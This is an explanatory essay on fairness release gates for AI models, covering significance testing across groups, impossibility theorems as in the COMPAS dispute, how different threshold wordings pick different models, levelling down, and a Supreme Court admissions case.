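Suppose a model treats 20 groups equally well, and a tester checks each for a disparity at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent.

The strictest common correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each test uses a level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 4,400 cases per group instead of 2,300. Bommasani and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%, so about four of their 82 flagged positions could be false alarms. That is acceptable for deciding which positions to investigate, and they note that the uncorrected count may be just as relevant to an agency choosing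 where to look.

Corrections also let a developer weaken a test by adding groups in which nobody expects a problem, because more evidence is then needed to show a problem in any of the others. It therefore matters who chooses the groups and when. A sensible list would be fairly short, fixed before the test, and limited to groups where there is some reason to expect trouble, such as scarce training data, harder cases or an unusual way of writing. Other combinations could go into a separate search whose findings would need confirmation.

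### Who has to prove what

One kind of release rule passes a model unless the tester finds a significant disparity between groups. Another fails it unless the data show that each group's error rate is acceptable. The first rule puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem, and the second puts it on the developer. When a group's sample is small, the first rule is more likely to pass a model that has a real disparity, and the second is more likely to fail a model whose error rates are acceptable.

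In the triage example, the model missed 1% of emergencies in group A and 11% in group B, and the limit was 3%. The table shows how often a model would pass each rule for group B, given the number of group B emergencies in the test. It assumes that the tester knows group A's rate precisely and uses one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Group B cases | Misses 11%: passes if no significant gap | Misses 11%: passes if bound is under 3% | Misses 1%: passes if no significant gap | Misses 1%: passes if bound is under 3% |
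|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0% | over 99% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| 100 | under 1% | under 1% | 98% | 37% |
| 500 | under 1% | under 1% | 97% | 93% |

Under the first rule, a developer with a bad model is most likely to pass by testing as few people from group B as possible. With ten cases, a model that misses one emergency in nine would usually pass. No model can pass the second rule with only ten cases, so a developer with a good model has a reason to collect more.

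*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes the first rule, certifying a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. Small samples have wide intervals, which are more likely to contain zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) improves on this by testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance, so a trivial gap in a huge sample no longer counts as a violation. But the test still requires proof of a violation, which a small sample will rarely provide.

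Drug regulators dealt with the same problem decades ago. A company that wants to sell a copy of a medicine must show that any difference from the original lies within a set margin. Reporting no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial could find none just by being tiny. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this method, called equivalence testing, to insurance prices. As under the RISED rule, the verdict depends on the whole confidence interval, here for the price gap between groups. A result that straddles the limit does not pass and leads to more data collection or a further step agreed in advance.

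All 34 companies whose Illinois car insurance quotes were tested with this method failed. Drivers in majority-non-white ZIP codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in majority-white ZIP codes with comparable risk. The insurance industry had objected that an earlier analysis of the same data measured risk too crudely.

Results near a limit can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different settings, such as lower precision, and checked whether gaps between groups stayed below 5 percentage points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

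The second rule holds back some good models. In the table, a model that misses only 1% fails almost two times in three when the test has 100 cases from group B. It would need just over 300 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. A model that misses 2%, which is closer to the limit, would need about 1,600 for the same chance.

Testing more groups also increases the number of cases each group needs. A tester who requires every group's bound to be under the limit doesn't need a correction to guard against false passes, because a model with one bad group still has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group. But a good model with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. To raise that to 95%, with a true rate of 1% in every group, the tester needs about 900 cases per group, or 18,000 emergencies in total.

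That is a lot of data, though not an absurd amount for a model with millions of users. For very small groups, it may be impossible to get. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups "unresolved" and publishing their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Without this label, the second rule would tempt developers to leave small groups off the list. The paper also suggests looking at other evidence, such as what information the model uses and how that information could lead to worse results for the group.

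### Borrowing strength across small groups

Statisticians who estimate poverty or illness in small districts have long used data from other districts to make their estimates less noisy. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to testing AI models on groups defined by more than one attribute, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) develops it further.

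The basic method takes a weighted average of a group's own measured rate and the rate that a statistical model predicts from the other groups:

estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of groups' true error rates around their predicted rates, and d is the sampling variance of this group's measured rate. Suppose groups typically differ from their predictions by 2 percentage points, and one group has a measured error rate of 10% and a predicted rate of 3%. With 900 cases from the group, the measurement is accurate to about 1 point, w is 0.8, and the estimate is 8.6%. With only 56 cases, it is accurate to about 4 points, w is 0.2, and the estimate is 4.4%.

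Kawano and colleagues tested their version on 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. They divided the responses into 63 groups by language model and type of conversation, made estimates from a tenth of the ratings, and compared them with the full data. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average confidence interval shrank from 15 points to 7. These groups also had the lowest satisfaction.

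Averaging across groups contributed little by itself. In a second experiment, on benchmark questions, most of the improvement came from extra information, such as how many earlier models had answered each question correctly. The method therefore needs a good predictor of where a model will fail.

Each group also needs a random sample, or at least one in which the tester knows each case's chance of selection. When Kawano and colleagues picked user-rejected responses about twice as often as others, the estimates were wrong, and more data didn't correct them. A developer who mostly reviews complaints has the same problem.

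The main danger for a release gate is that the method can underestimate a group's error rate. In the worked example, if the group with 56 cases really has a 10% error rate, the estimate is less than half the true rate. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), on estimating school results for small groups, warns that estimation errors grow when a group differs from those whose data it borrows. In Kawano and colleagues' tests, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value, as they should, but that is an average over all groups, and the exceptions could include the one group unlike the rest.

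Data borrowed from other groups is better evidence for holding a release than for approving it. If a small group's estimated error rate is above the limit even after the other groups' data has pulled it down, the tester has good reason to hold the release. If the estimate is below the limit only because of the borrowed data, the group still needs more cases of its own.

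## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with plenty of cases from every group, one measure can show a large disparity where another shows almost none. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a medium or high risk rating meant about the same for both groups. ProPublica's figures largely support this, since 63% of Black defendants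 and 59% of White defendants with such a rating had a new arrest.

Both sides had calculated correctly. They disagreed about which numbers should be equal.

### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that simple arithmetic connects the two findings. For a group of N people with base rate p, let FNR be the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision.

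1. The group contains pN positive cases, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of negative cases, which is (1 − p)N.

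N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
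| Positive cases | 500 | 200 |
| Positive cases caught | 400 | 160 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Negative cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The fourfold difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so a better model would not change the ratio. With a precision of 99% and a false negative rate of 1%, the false positive rates would be 1% and 0.25%, and the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than one. It therefore matters a great deal whether a gate limits the ratio or the difference.

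One exception is a model that never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rates can also be equal across groups, even if it misses many cases.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, these base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested White defendants. Its slightly better precision for Black defendants offset only part of that effect.

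The developer of such a tool can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as White defendants would have raised their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. If COMPAS had instead had the same error rates for Black defendants as for White defendants, its precision would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Chouldechova thinks this option may often be the best, and a developer can achieve it by setting a different cut-off for each group. The choice is also less stark than it sounds, because allowing precision to differ by even 5 points makes a wide range of error rates possible.

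### The theorem for risk scores

Many models give a score and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

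"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't have it. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome but nothing about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's or a doctor's estimates as well as to software.

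If scores are calibrated within a group, they add up to the number of positive cases in that group. For example, if 100 people each have a score of 30%, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them turn out positive.

For the two groups in the table, let x be the average score of the negative cases and y the average score of the positive cases. Each average must be the same in both groups. Group A has 500 of each kind of case, so 500x + 500y = 500, or x + y = 1. Group B has 800 negative cases and 200 positive ones, so 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every negative case has a score of zero and every positive case a score of 100%.

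If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless because it doesn't distinguish one person from another.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate their theorem, which is not specific to medicine, with a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must skew the estimates for at least one sex, give higher average estimates to non-carriers of one sex than of the other, or do the same for carriers.

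### What small tolerances allow

No gate would require the conditions to hold exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, but its bound is loose. If each condition holds to within 1%, either the base rates are within about 10 percentage points of each other or the positive cases have an average score of at least about 0.9. With a tolerance of 5%, the figures are about 32 points and 0.68. The base rates in the COMPAS data are only 12 points apart, so the theorem does not rule out a tool that meets all the conditions on that data to within 5%.

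Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the bound with an exact equation. It assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of positive cases − A's share of negative cases)

Imbalance is the gap in average scores between members of the two groups with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap in actual outcomes between members with the same score. Both are averages weighted toward outcomes and scores where the two groups overlap. The mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the outcomes.

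We can apply this to the table by giving every flagged person a score of 80% and everyone else a score of 11%, which are the shares of positive cases among the flagged and the unflagged. The mean squared error is then 0.118. Group A has 71% of the positive cases and 38% of the negative ones, so the right-hand side is about 0.039. The gap in false positive rates accounts for only 0.016 of this. The other 0.023 comes from the gap in positive cases among unflagged people, which the table doesn't show and which is 20% in group A but only 5% in group B. In a triage system, an all-clear would be four times as likely to be wrong for someone in group A as for someone in group B.

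Making a score more accurate reduces the total unfairness across the criteria, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one criterion to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. These methods also made the scores less accurate, which raised the total unfairness.

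But a small total doesn't show that a model is fair, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The equation in this form also fails when the outcome is a quantity, such as the cost of a patient's care. For such outcomes, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups have different averages.

In an empirical study, Bell and colleagues (2023) found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to meet several fairness criteria at once, especially with accurate models. The theorems are therefore a poor reason to reject a release gate that tolerates modest gaps between groups.

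### Calibrated scores with equal decision errors

A hospital could show doctors a calibrated score and use a separate rule to decide whom to call in. Penn and Patty (2026) explain in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because calibration applies to the score and the equal error rates apply to the decision.

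Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decision, so its precision has to differ between the groups. Suppose the rule has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups from the table. In group A it flags 450 people, of whom 400 are positive cases, so its precision is 89%. In group B it flags 240 people, of whom 160 are positive cases, so its precision is 67%. Staff who saw only the flags would have reason to take those from group B less seriously.

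Making both error rates equal across groups usually makes decisions less informative, and the loss tends to fall on the group whose outcomes are easier to predict. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculated the most informative decision rules with equal error rates on three datasets, each split at random ten times. In all 30 cases, the rule was no less informative for the harder-to-predict group than the best cut-off for that group alone. Any loss was therefore in the other group, which is a form of levelling down.

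### Equal selection rates and longer checklists

The rule with equal error rates flags 45% of group A and 24% of group B. If a flag meant a job offer, the impact ratio would be 0.53, far below the four-fifths threshold. The 21-point gap equals the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.7, the rule's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. As long as the error rates stay equal, the gap can shrink only if the rule becomes less informative.

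Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general result that when base rates differ between groups, a score with equal selection rates and equal error rates at every cut-off carries no information about the outcome. Under the same condition, no score can have equal selection rates at every cut-off and be calibrated in each group. An employer can therefore use a tool that is equally accurate for every group and still have to explain its selection rates.

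One paper's main theorem, named after the Pokémon slogan "Gotta catch 'em all", applies to checklists of fairness criteria. It assumes that the data differ in some way between two groups, and that each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of the data. A model that satisfies any finite number of these criteria will violate another one. Unlike the older theorems, this holds even if the base rates are equal.

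For example, suppose everyone in one group is 40, while half of the other group is 20 and half is 60. The two groups have the same average age, but their ages are spread differently. Two other groups could have the same average and the same spread and still differ in another way. In the proof, the difference between the groups is an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction. If every measurement is zero, the arrow must point in a direction that no criterion measures.

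The theorem is a limited objection to checklists because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that harm nobody. In the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure. The theorem means that passing a list of tests can't certify a model as fair in every respect. But a gate can make a narrower claim that a finite test can support, such as that the model misses no more than 3% of emergencies in each tested group.

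### Groups that are harder to predict

Equalizing error rates can also raise the overall error rate when base rates are the same, if one group's cases are harder, as Chen and colleagues showed. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that if two groups have equal error rates, the overall rate can't be lower than the lowest rate any rule could achieve for the harder group.

If no model in the triage example could miss fewer than 11% of group B's emergencies, equal miss rates would mean missing at least 11% of every group's emergencies, with no benefit to group B.

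Than proves the same bound when 11% is only the best that one type of model can do. Another type might do better, so a release reviewer needs to know whether a group's error rate is the lowest possible or only the lowest achieved so far.

A third theorem applies to learning from limited data, even when the data contain no errors and a perfect rule exists. For any learning method, there is some yes-or-no task on which the expected ratio between the groups' errors is at least a quarter. This doesn't rule out equal errors, which have a ratio of one. Than also argues that a strict limit on the ratio can require exponentially more data. But the inequality behind this argument applies to every learning method, with or without such a limit, so it doesn't show that the limit increases the amount of data needed.

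Than also points out that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are tiny. If one group's error rate is 0.1% and another's is 0.001%, the ratio is 100. The paper's second theorem therefore uses a floor, so the ratio stops growing once the lower rate falls below a set level.

### When people can change the base rate

All of these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty consider cases where people choose the behaviour that a model predicts, such as paying their taxes in full, and know in advance how the model will classify them. An institution that can influence the choice may be able to make the base rates equal, and then the theorems no longer apply.

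The method first equalises the error rates, if necessary by adding randomness to the decisions. It then adjusts what the decision is worth to each group until both groups comply at the same rate, which also makes precision equal.

Suppose a favourable decision goes to 80% of people who comply and 10% of those who don't. Complying then raises a person's chance by 70 percentage points, so complying is worthwhile if it costs less than 70% of the decision's value. If complying costs every member of one group $70 more, the decision must be worth $100 more to each of them for the group to comply at the same rate.

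The statistical disparity is gone, but the same decision now has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty show that this is unavoidable when one group faces consistently higher costs. If neither group does, equal consequences can remove the disparity, although in some cases only by discouraging compliance.

The result is of little use for many release gates. As Penn and Patty say, it doesn't apply to medical diagnoses or anything else that people can't change in response to the rule. For example, incentives can't change whether a message describes a heart attack.

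### Which error a gate should limit

A release gate can't require every rate to be equal, so whoever writes it has to decide which error matters, based on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considers a high-risk label that leads to a longer sentence. If the label adds a year, the average sentence of people who would not reoffend differs between the groups by one year times the gap in false positive rates, or about two and a half months with the COMPAS figures. If the label instead brings support, people wrongly rated low risk lose out, so the gate should limit false negatives. In emergency triage, the worst error is usually missing an urgent case, though enough false alarms could overwhelm the staff who respond.

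If a gate names a specific error, none of these theorems rules out a low rate of that error in every group. Groups A and B in the first table would both meet the 20% limit that Basu and colleagues set for each error rate, even though their base rates differ and one group's false positive rate is four times the other's. A gate could also require precision and the false negative rate to be equal across groups, as they are in that table, if it let the false positive rate vary. But it can't require all three to be equal across groups when base rates differ and the model raises some false alarms.

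The theorems also don't excuse a gap that poor data caused, because better data could narrow it without making the model worse for anyone.

Even the base rates may be wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, but courts care about crimes, and Chouldechova notes that US police at the time solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police catch 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, with no difference in behaviour at all. (These catch rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

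A developer who blames a gap on base rates should therefore have to show that the rates differ, that the labels are equally reliable for both groups, and that the difference is large enough to account for the gap. Even that would explain only why some gap exists, because another cut-off or decision rule could have produced a less harmful one.

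## Six ways to write the threshold and their different verdicts

Even after someone has decided which error to limit, the wording of the limit can determine which model passes. In the earlier invented triage example, group A sends 90,000 messages describing emergencies and group B sends 10,000. The developer wants to replace a version that misses 1.5% of group A's emergencies and 12% of group B's. It has three candidates, including X, the model from the original example.

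| | In use | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in group A | 1.5% (1,350) | 1% (900) | 2% (1,800) | 11% (9,900) |
| Missed in group B | 12% (1,200) | 11% (1,100) | 4% (400) | 11% (1,100) |
| Missed in total | 2,550 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 11,000 |

Six plausible rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error at most 3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 11.0% | X, Y |
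| Ratio of success rates at least 0.8 | 89/99 = 0.90 | 96/98 = 0.98 | 89/89 = 1 | X, Y, Z |
| Ratio of error rates at most 1.25 | 11/1 = 11 | 4/2 = 2 | 11/11 = 1 | Z |
| Difference at most 3 points | 11 − 1 = 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 11 − 11 = 0 | Y, Z |
| Every group at most 5% | Worst: 11% | Worst: 4% | Worst: 11% | Y |
| No group worse than before | A: 1% against 1.5%; B: 11% against 12% | A: 2% against 1.5% | A: 11% against 1.5% | X |

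Each version passes at least three rules, and none passes all six. Three of the rules pass only one version, and each of those three picks a different one. (The table treats the rates as exactly known. A real gate would compare confidence bounds with the limits.)

### Ratios and differences when errors are rare

The rule on success rates is the four-fifths rule applied to the share of emergencies caught. X passes because it catches 89% of group B's emergencies, which is more than four-fifths of the 99% it catches in group A, although it misses group B's emergencies eleven times as often. A model that misses a share e of group A's emergencies can miss up to 0.2 + 0.8e of group B's and still pass. Even a model that caught every emergency in group A could miss a fifth of those in group B.

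In hiring, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates. Selection is usually the rarer outcome, and ratios react strongly to changes in rare outcomes. In triage, catching an emergency is the common outcome, so a ratio of catch rates is less sensitive. If we apply the rule to miss rates instead, the higher rate can be at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the lower one. When the model misses 1% of group A's emergencies, this change lowers the most it may miss in group B from 20.8% to 1.25%. The two versions set the same limit only when the model misses 44% of group A's emergencies.

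The ratio of error rates has the opposite weakness. Y fails with a ratio of 2, and so would a model that missed 0.01% in one group and 0.02% in the other. A floor under the lower rate, like the one Than uses, fixes this but changes what the rule does. If the gate counts any lower rate below 4% as 4%, a model that does better than 4% for one group can miss up to 5% in the other. For models that serve at least one group well, the rule then becomes a limit on each group's error rate, so Y passes and X still fails.

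A limit on the difference in error rates does not depend on how common the errors are. A three-point limit allows rates of 40% and 43%, a gap few patients would notice, but it also allows 0.1% and 3.1%, where one group has 31 times the risk of the other.

### Levelling down

Z passes the error-ratio rule and the difference rule, both of which X fails, even though Z is no better than X for group B and far worse for group A. A developer could turn X into Z without new data or research by discarding about a tenth of the model's correct alerts for group A, which would cause 9,000 more missed emergencies. Reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down.

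Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness software levels down by default. They imagine a lung cancer prediction system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developer can change Black patients' ratings from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with the least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra scans become too many to justify further changes, and a gap may remain. The only way left to close it is to change some White patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which leaves more of their cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

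Software does this because a parity requirement limits the gap between groups but doesn't set the level. Two groups can have equal detection rates at 90% or at 50%. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing a group's rate loses the least accuracy when it flips the cases the model is least sure about, and both groups have such cases. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other group's rate would mean overriding confident predictions, so the most accurate solution is to move the two groups' rates towards each other.

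To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran, with small changes, the tutorial code of two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On census data about income, they equalised three rates in turn, and each time one sex's rate rose and the other's fell. A test on German credit data had the same result. Unlike group B under Z, the worse-served group gained in these tests, so the results show both levelling up and levelling down. But the usual fairness report gives only the size of the gap, and readers can't tell from it how much of each occurred. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate in every group.

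Levelling down isn't always wrong. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage rights, the county suspended all marriage licences until the law was settled, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. (Jackson, Mississippi, had done something superficially similar decades earlier, when it closed its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them.) Levelling down can also make sense for scarce goods, when one group has too little because another has too much. Correct diagnoses are rarely scarce in this way, but alerts can be if staff can answer only a fixed number.

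Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach at least a certain rate. Under such a rule, a developer gains nothing by making a group worse off. When the researchers applied one to the census data, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. However, models built this way are typically less accurate than models with the same gap that level down. In triage, that would mostly mean more false alarms. The 5% limit for every group in the table is a minimum rate constraint.

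### Fairness corrections in eight evaluations

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how reliably a parity correction narrows the gap between groups. The correction, a Fairlearn tool, sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. Narla applied it in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm loans, with two or three models in each, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the model flagged members of each group.

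The correction narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap started above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four combinations where it started below 5 points. For one farm loan model, the gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured them. The COMPAS test set, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups of that size set the highest or lowest rate. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 gaps. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using data outside the model's training data. The widened small gaps are weaker evidence, because there are only four cases and two of the three failures are farm loan models. The eight evaluations also use only seven datasets, since two use the same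 law school records.

The loss in accuracy varied a great deal. On the law school data, the gap shrank by 96–97% for three models, but accuracy fell by 1 percentage point for one of them and by 15 and 16 points for the other two.

The most useful result for anyone writing a threshold comes from a consumer loan model that predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, so the two rates were nearly equal. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%, when only 20% of all borrowers had defaulted. The largest gap between quarters barely changed, from 2.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The ratio improved because all the rates had risen about tenfold or more.

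The parity requirement may not have caused that rise. Unlike the original model, the tool also gave equal weight to borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid when it chose the cut-offs, and Narla did not test that change separately. Either way, a gate that checked only the ratio would have approved a model that wrongly flagged far more people.

### The ethical case for each rule

Under a limit on the average error, a missed heart attack counts the same whoever has it, so the best version is X, which has the fewest misses at 2,000. Group A is nine times as large as group B, so one percentage point is 900 messages in group A and 100 in group B. Y's miss rate is one point higher than X's in group A and seven points lower in group B, so Y misses 900 more emergencies in group A and catches 700 more in group B, for 200 more misses overall. The objection to counting this way is that a small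 improvement for a large group can outweigh almost any harm to a small one.

The rules on ratios and differences are based on the value of equality. People who get worse service than others from the same system can fairly complain of unequal treatment, even if the service is better than nothing, and a persistent gap can suggest that the developer cared less about them. But someone who valued only equality would have to prefer Z to Y. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling down objection, and most egalitarians respond that equality is one value among several. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as a warning sign but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. The rule on success rates has no ethical justification of its own, because it also measures equality, but on a scale that hardly moves when errors are rare.

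Another view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On this view, Y beats X if a miss in group B counts for more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times a miss in group A. That extra weight isn't obviously justified, because a person whose emergency the model misses is equally badly off in either group. It needs some other basis, such as the higher risk that everyone in group B faces beforehand, or their having fewer doctors nearby.

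The 5% limit expresses the idea that everyone is entitled to a good enough service, which philosophers call sufficientarianism. It is the only one of the six rules that rejects both X and Z. Its verdict depends heavily on the number chosen, and it ignores any inequality below that number, so a model that missed 0.1% of emergencies in one group and 4.9% in the other would pass. It can also backfire when nobody can build a model that meets it. If 11% were the lowest achievable miss rate for group B, the rule would block X and leave the current version in use, which misses 550 more emergencies than X and is worse for both groups.

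The case for making no group worse off is that nobody's service should get worse so that someone else's can improve, especially if they have come to rely on it. The rule strongly favors the status quo. Y fails because group A's error rate would rise by half a point, even though Y would catch 800 more of group B's emergencies than the version in use and 350 more overall.

### Training for the worst-served group

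Developers can also build priority for the worst-served group into training. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Ordinary training minimises an average loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), in which each group counts according to its share of the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, points out that these shares can be an accident of which tests doctors happened to order. Group DRO replaces them with the least favourable weights possible:

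minimise over models f: max over weights λ of [λ₁L₁(f) + λ₂L₂(f) + …]

L₁ and L₂ are the groups' losses, and the weights add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the least favourable weights are 1 for the group with the higher loss and 0 for the other. The model's score is therefore its worst group's loss. If the error rates in the triage example were the losses, X would score 11%, Y 4% and Z 11%, and the method would choose Y.

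The developer needs to know which group each training example belongs to. In the setup that *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes, the finished model doesn't need this information about its users. That is an advantage over separate cut-offs for each group, which require information about each user's group.

Group DRO ranks X and Z equally, despite the 9,000 extra misses. If no model could get group B's error below 11%, getting group A's error below 11% would not improve a model's ranking. Choosing the model with the lowest average error when worst-group errors are tied solves this problem. A gate would still need a limit on worst-group error, because the lowest achievable level may be too high to accept.

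### Other groups, the old version or the alternative

Whether a group is "worse off" depends on what it is compared with. The ratio and difference rules compare each group with the other groups, and the last rule in the table compares each group with how it fared before. A rule could also compare the model with what people would use if the developer released nothing.

Suppose that without any model, group A would phone a nurse who misses 3% of emergencies, while most people in group B would have to judge for themselves and would miss 30%. X would then be an improvement for both groups, and refusing to release it because of its 10-point gap would mainly hurt group B. This comparison measures what the release changes, which is a strong argument for using it. But it sets the lowest standard for the people with the worst alternatives, and a developer could use it to justify almost any service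 to people who can't see a doctor. The alternative is also hard to measure and may not last, because a health service that adopts the model might stop paying for the nurse.

Comparing with the previous version is easier, because testers can run both versions on the same cases. But the past may not be a fair baseline, and the US Supreme Court is about to consider a similar issue.

### The magnet-school case

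On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, about admission to four selective "magnet" middle schools in Maryland. The county used to choose among children whose parents had applied, based mainly on grades, test scores and teachers' recommendations. It now screens every fifth-grader and holds a lottery among those with high grades and a test score in the top 15% among students at schools with similar poverty levels. Asian American children in the county tend to go to low-poverty schools, where reaching the top 15% takes a higher score.

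A parents' group argues that the county designed its admissions to reduce the number of Asian American students. Because the rules don't mention race, the group has to show both a discriminatory purpose and a disproportionate effect. Whether there was such an effect depends on the baseline. According to court records in the Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026), the Asian American share of students admitted to Takoma Park Middle School fell from 35.4% to 20.8% in the lottery's first year. Yet Asian American children made up 13.2% of applicants, so they were still more likely to get in than the average applicant.

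The same federal judge reached opposite conclusions with the two baselines. In 2021, when the parents were challenging an earlier procedure, the judge compared admissions before and after the change and found a disproportionate effect. In 2022, the judge compared admissions under the lottery with the applicant pool, found no such effect and dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in February 2026.

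Appeals judge Toby Heytens made the argument for using the applicant pool in a similar case about a Virginia high school. He wrote that a before-and-after comparison "creates a floor against which all future policies will be judged". Any institution that had unintentionally favoured one group would then find it very hard to change. The Montgomery County Board of Education, in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), adds that the question is whether admission is harder for one group than for others, which a drop in a single year isn't enough to show. It denies that the lower courts have made the applicant pool a fixed test.

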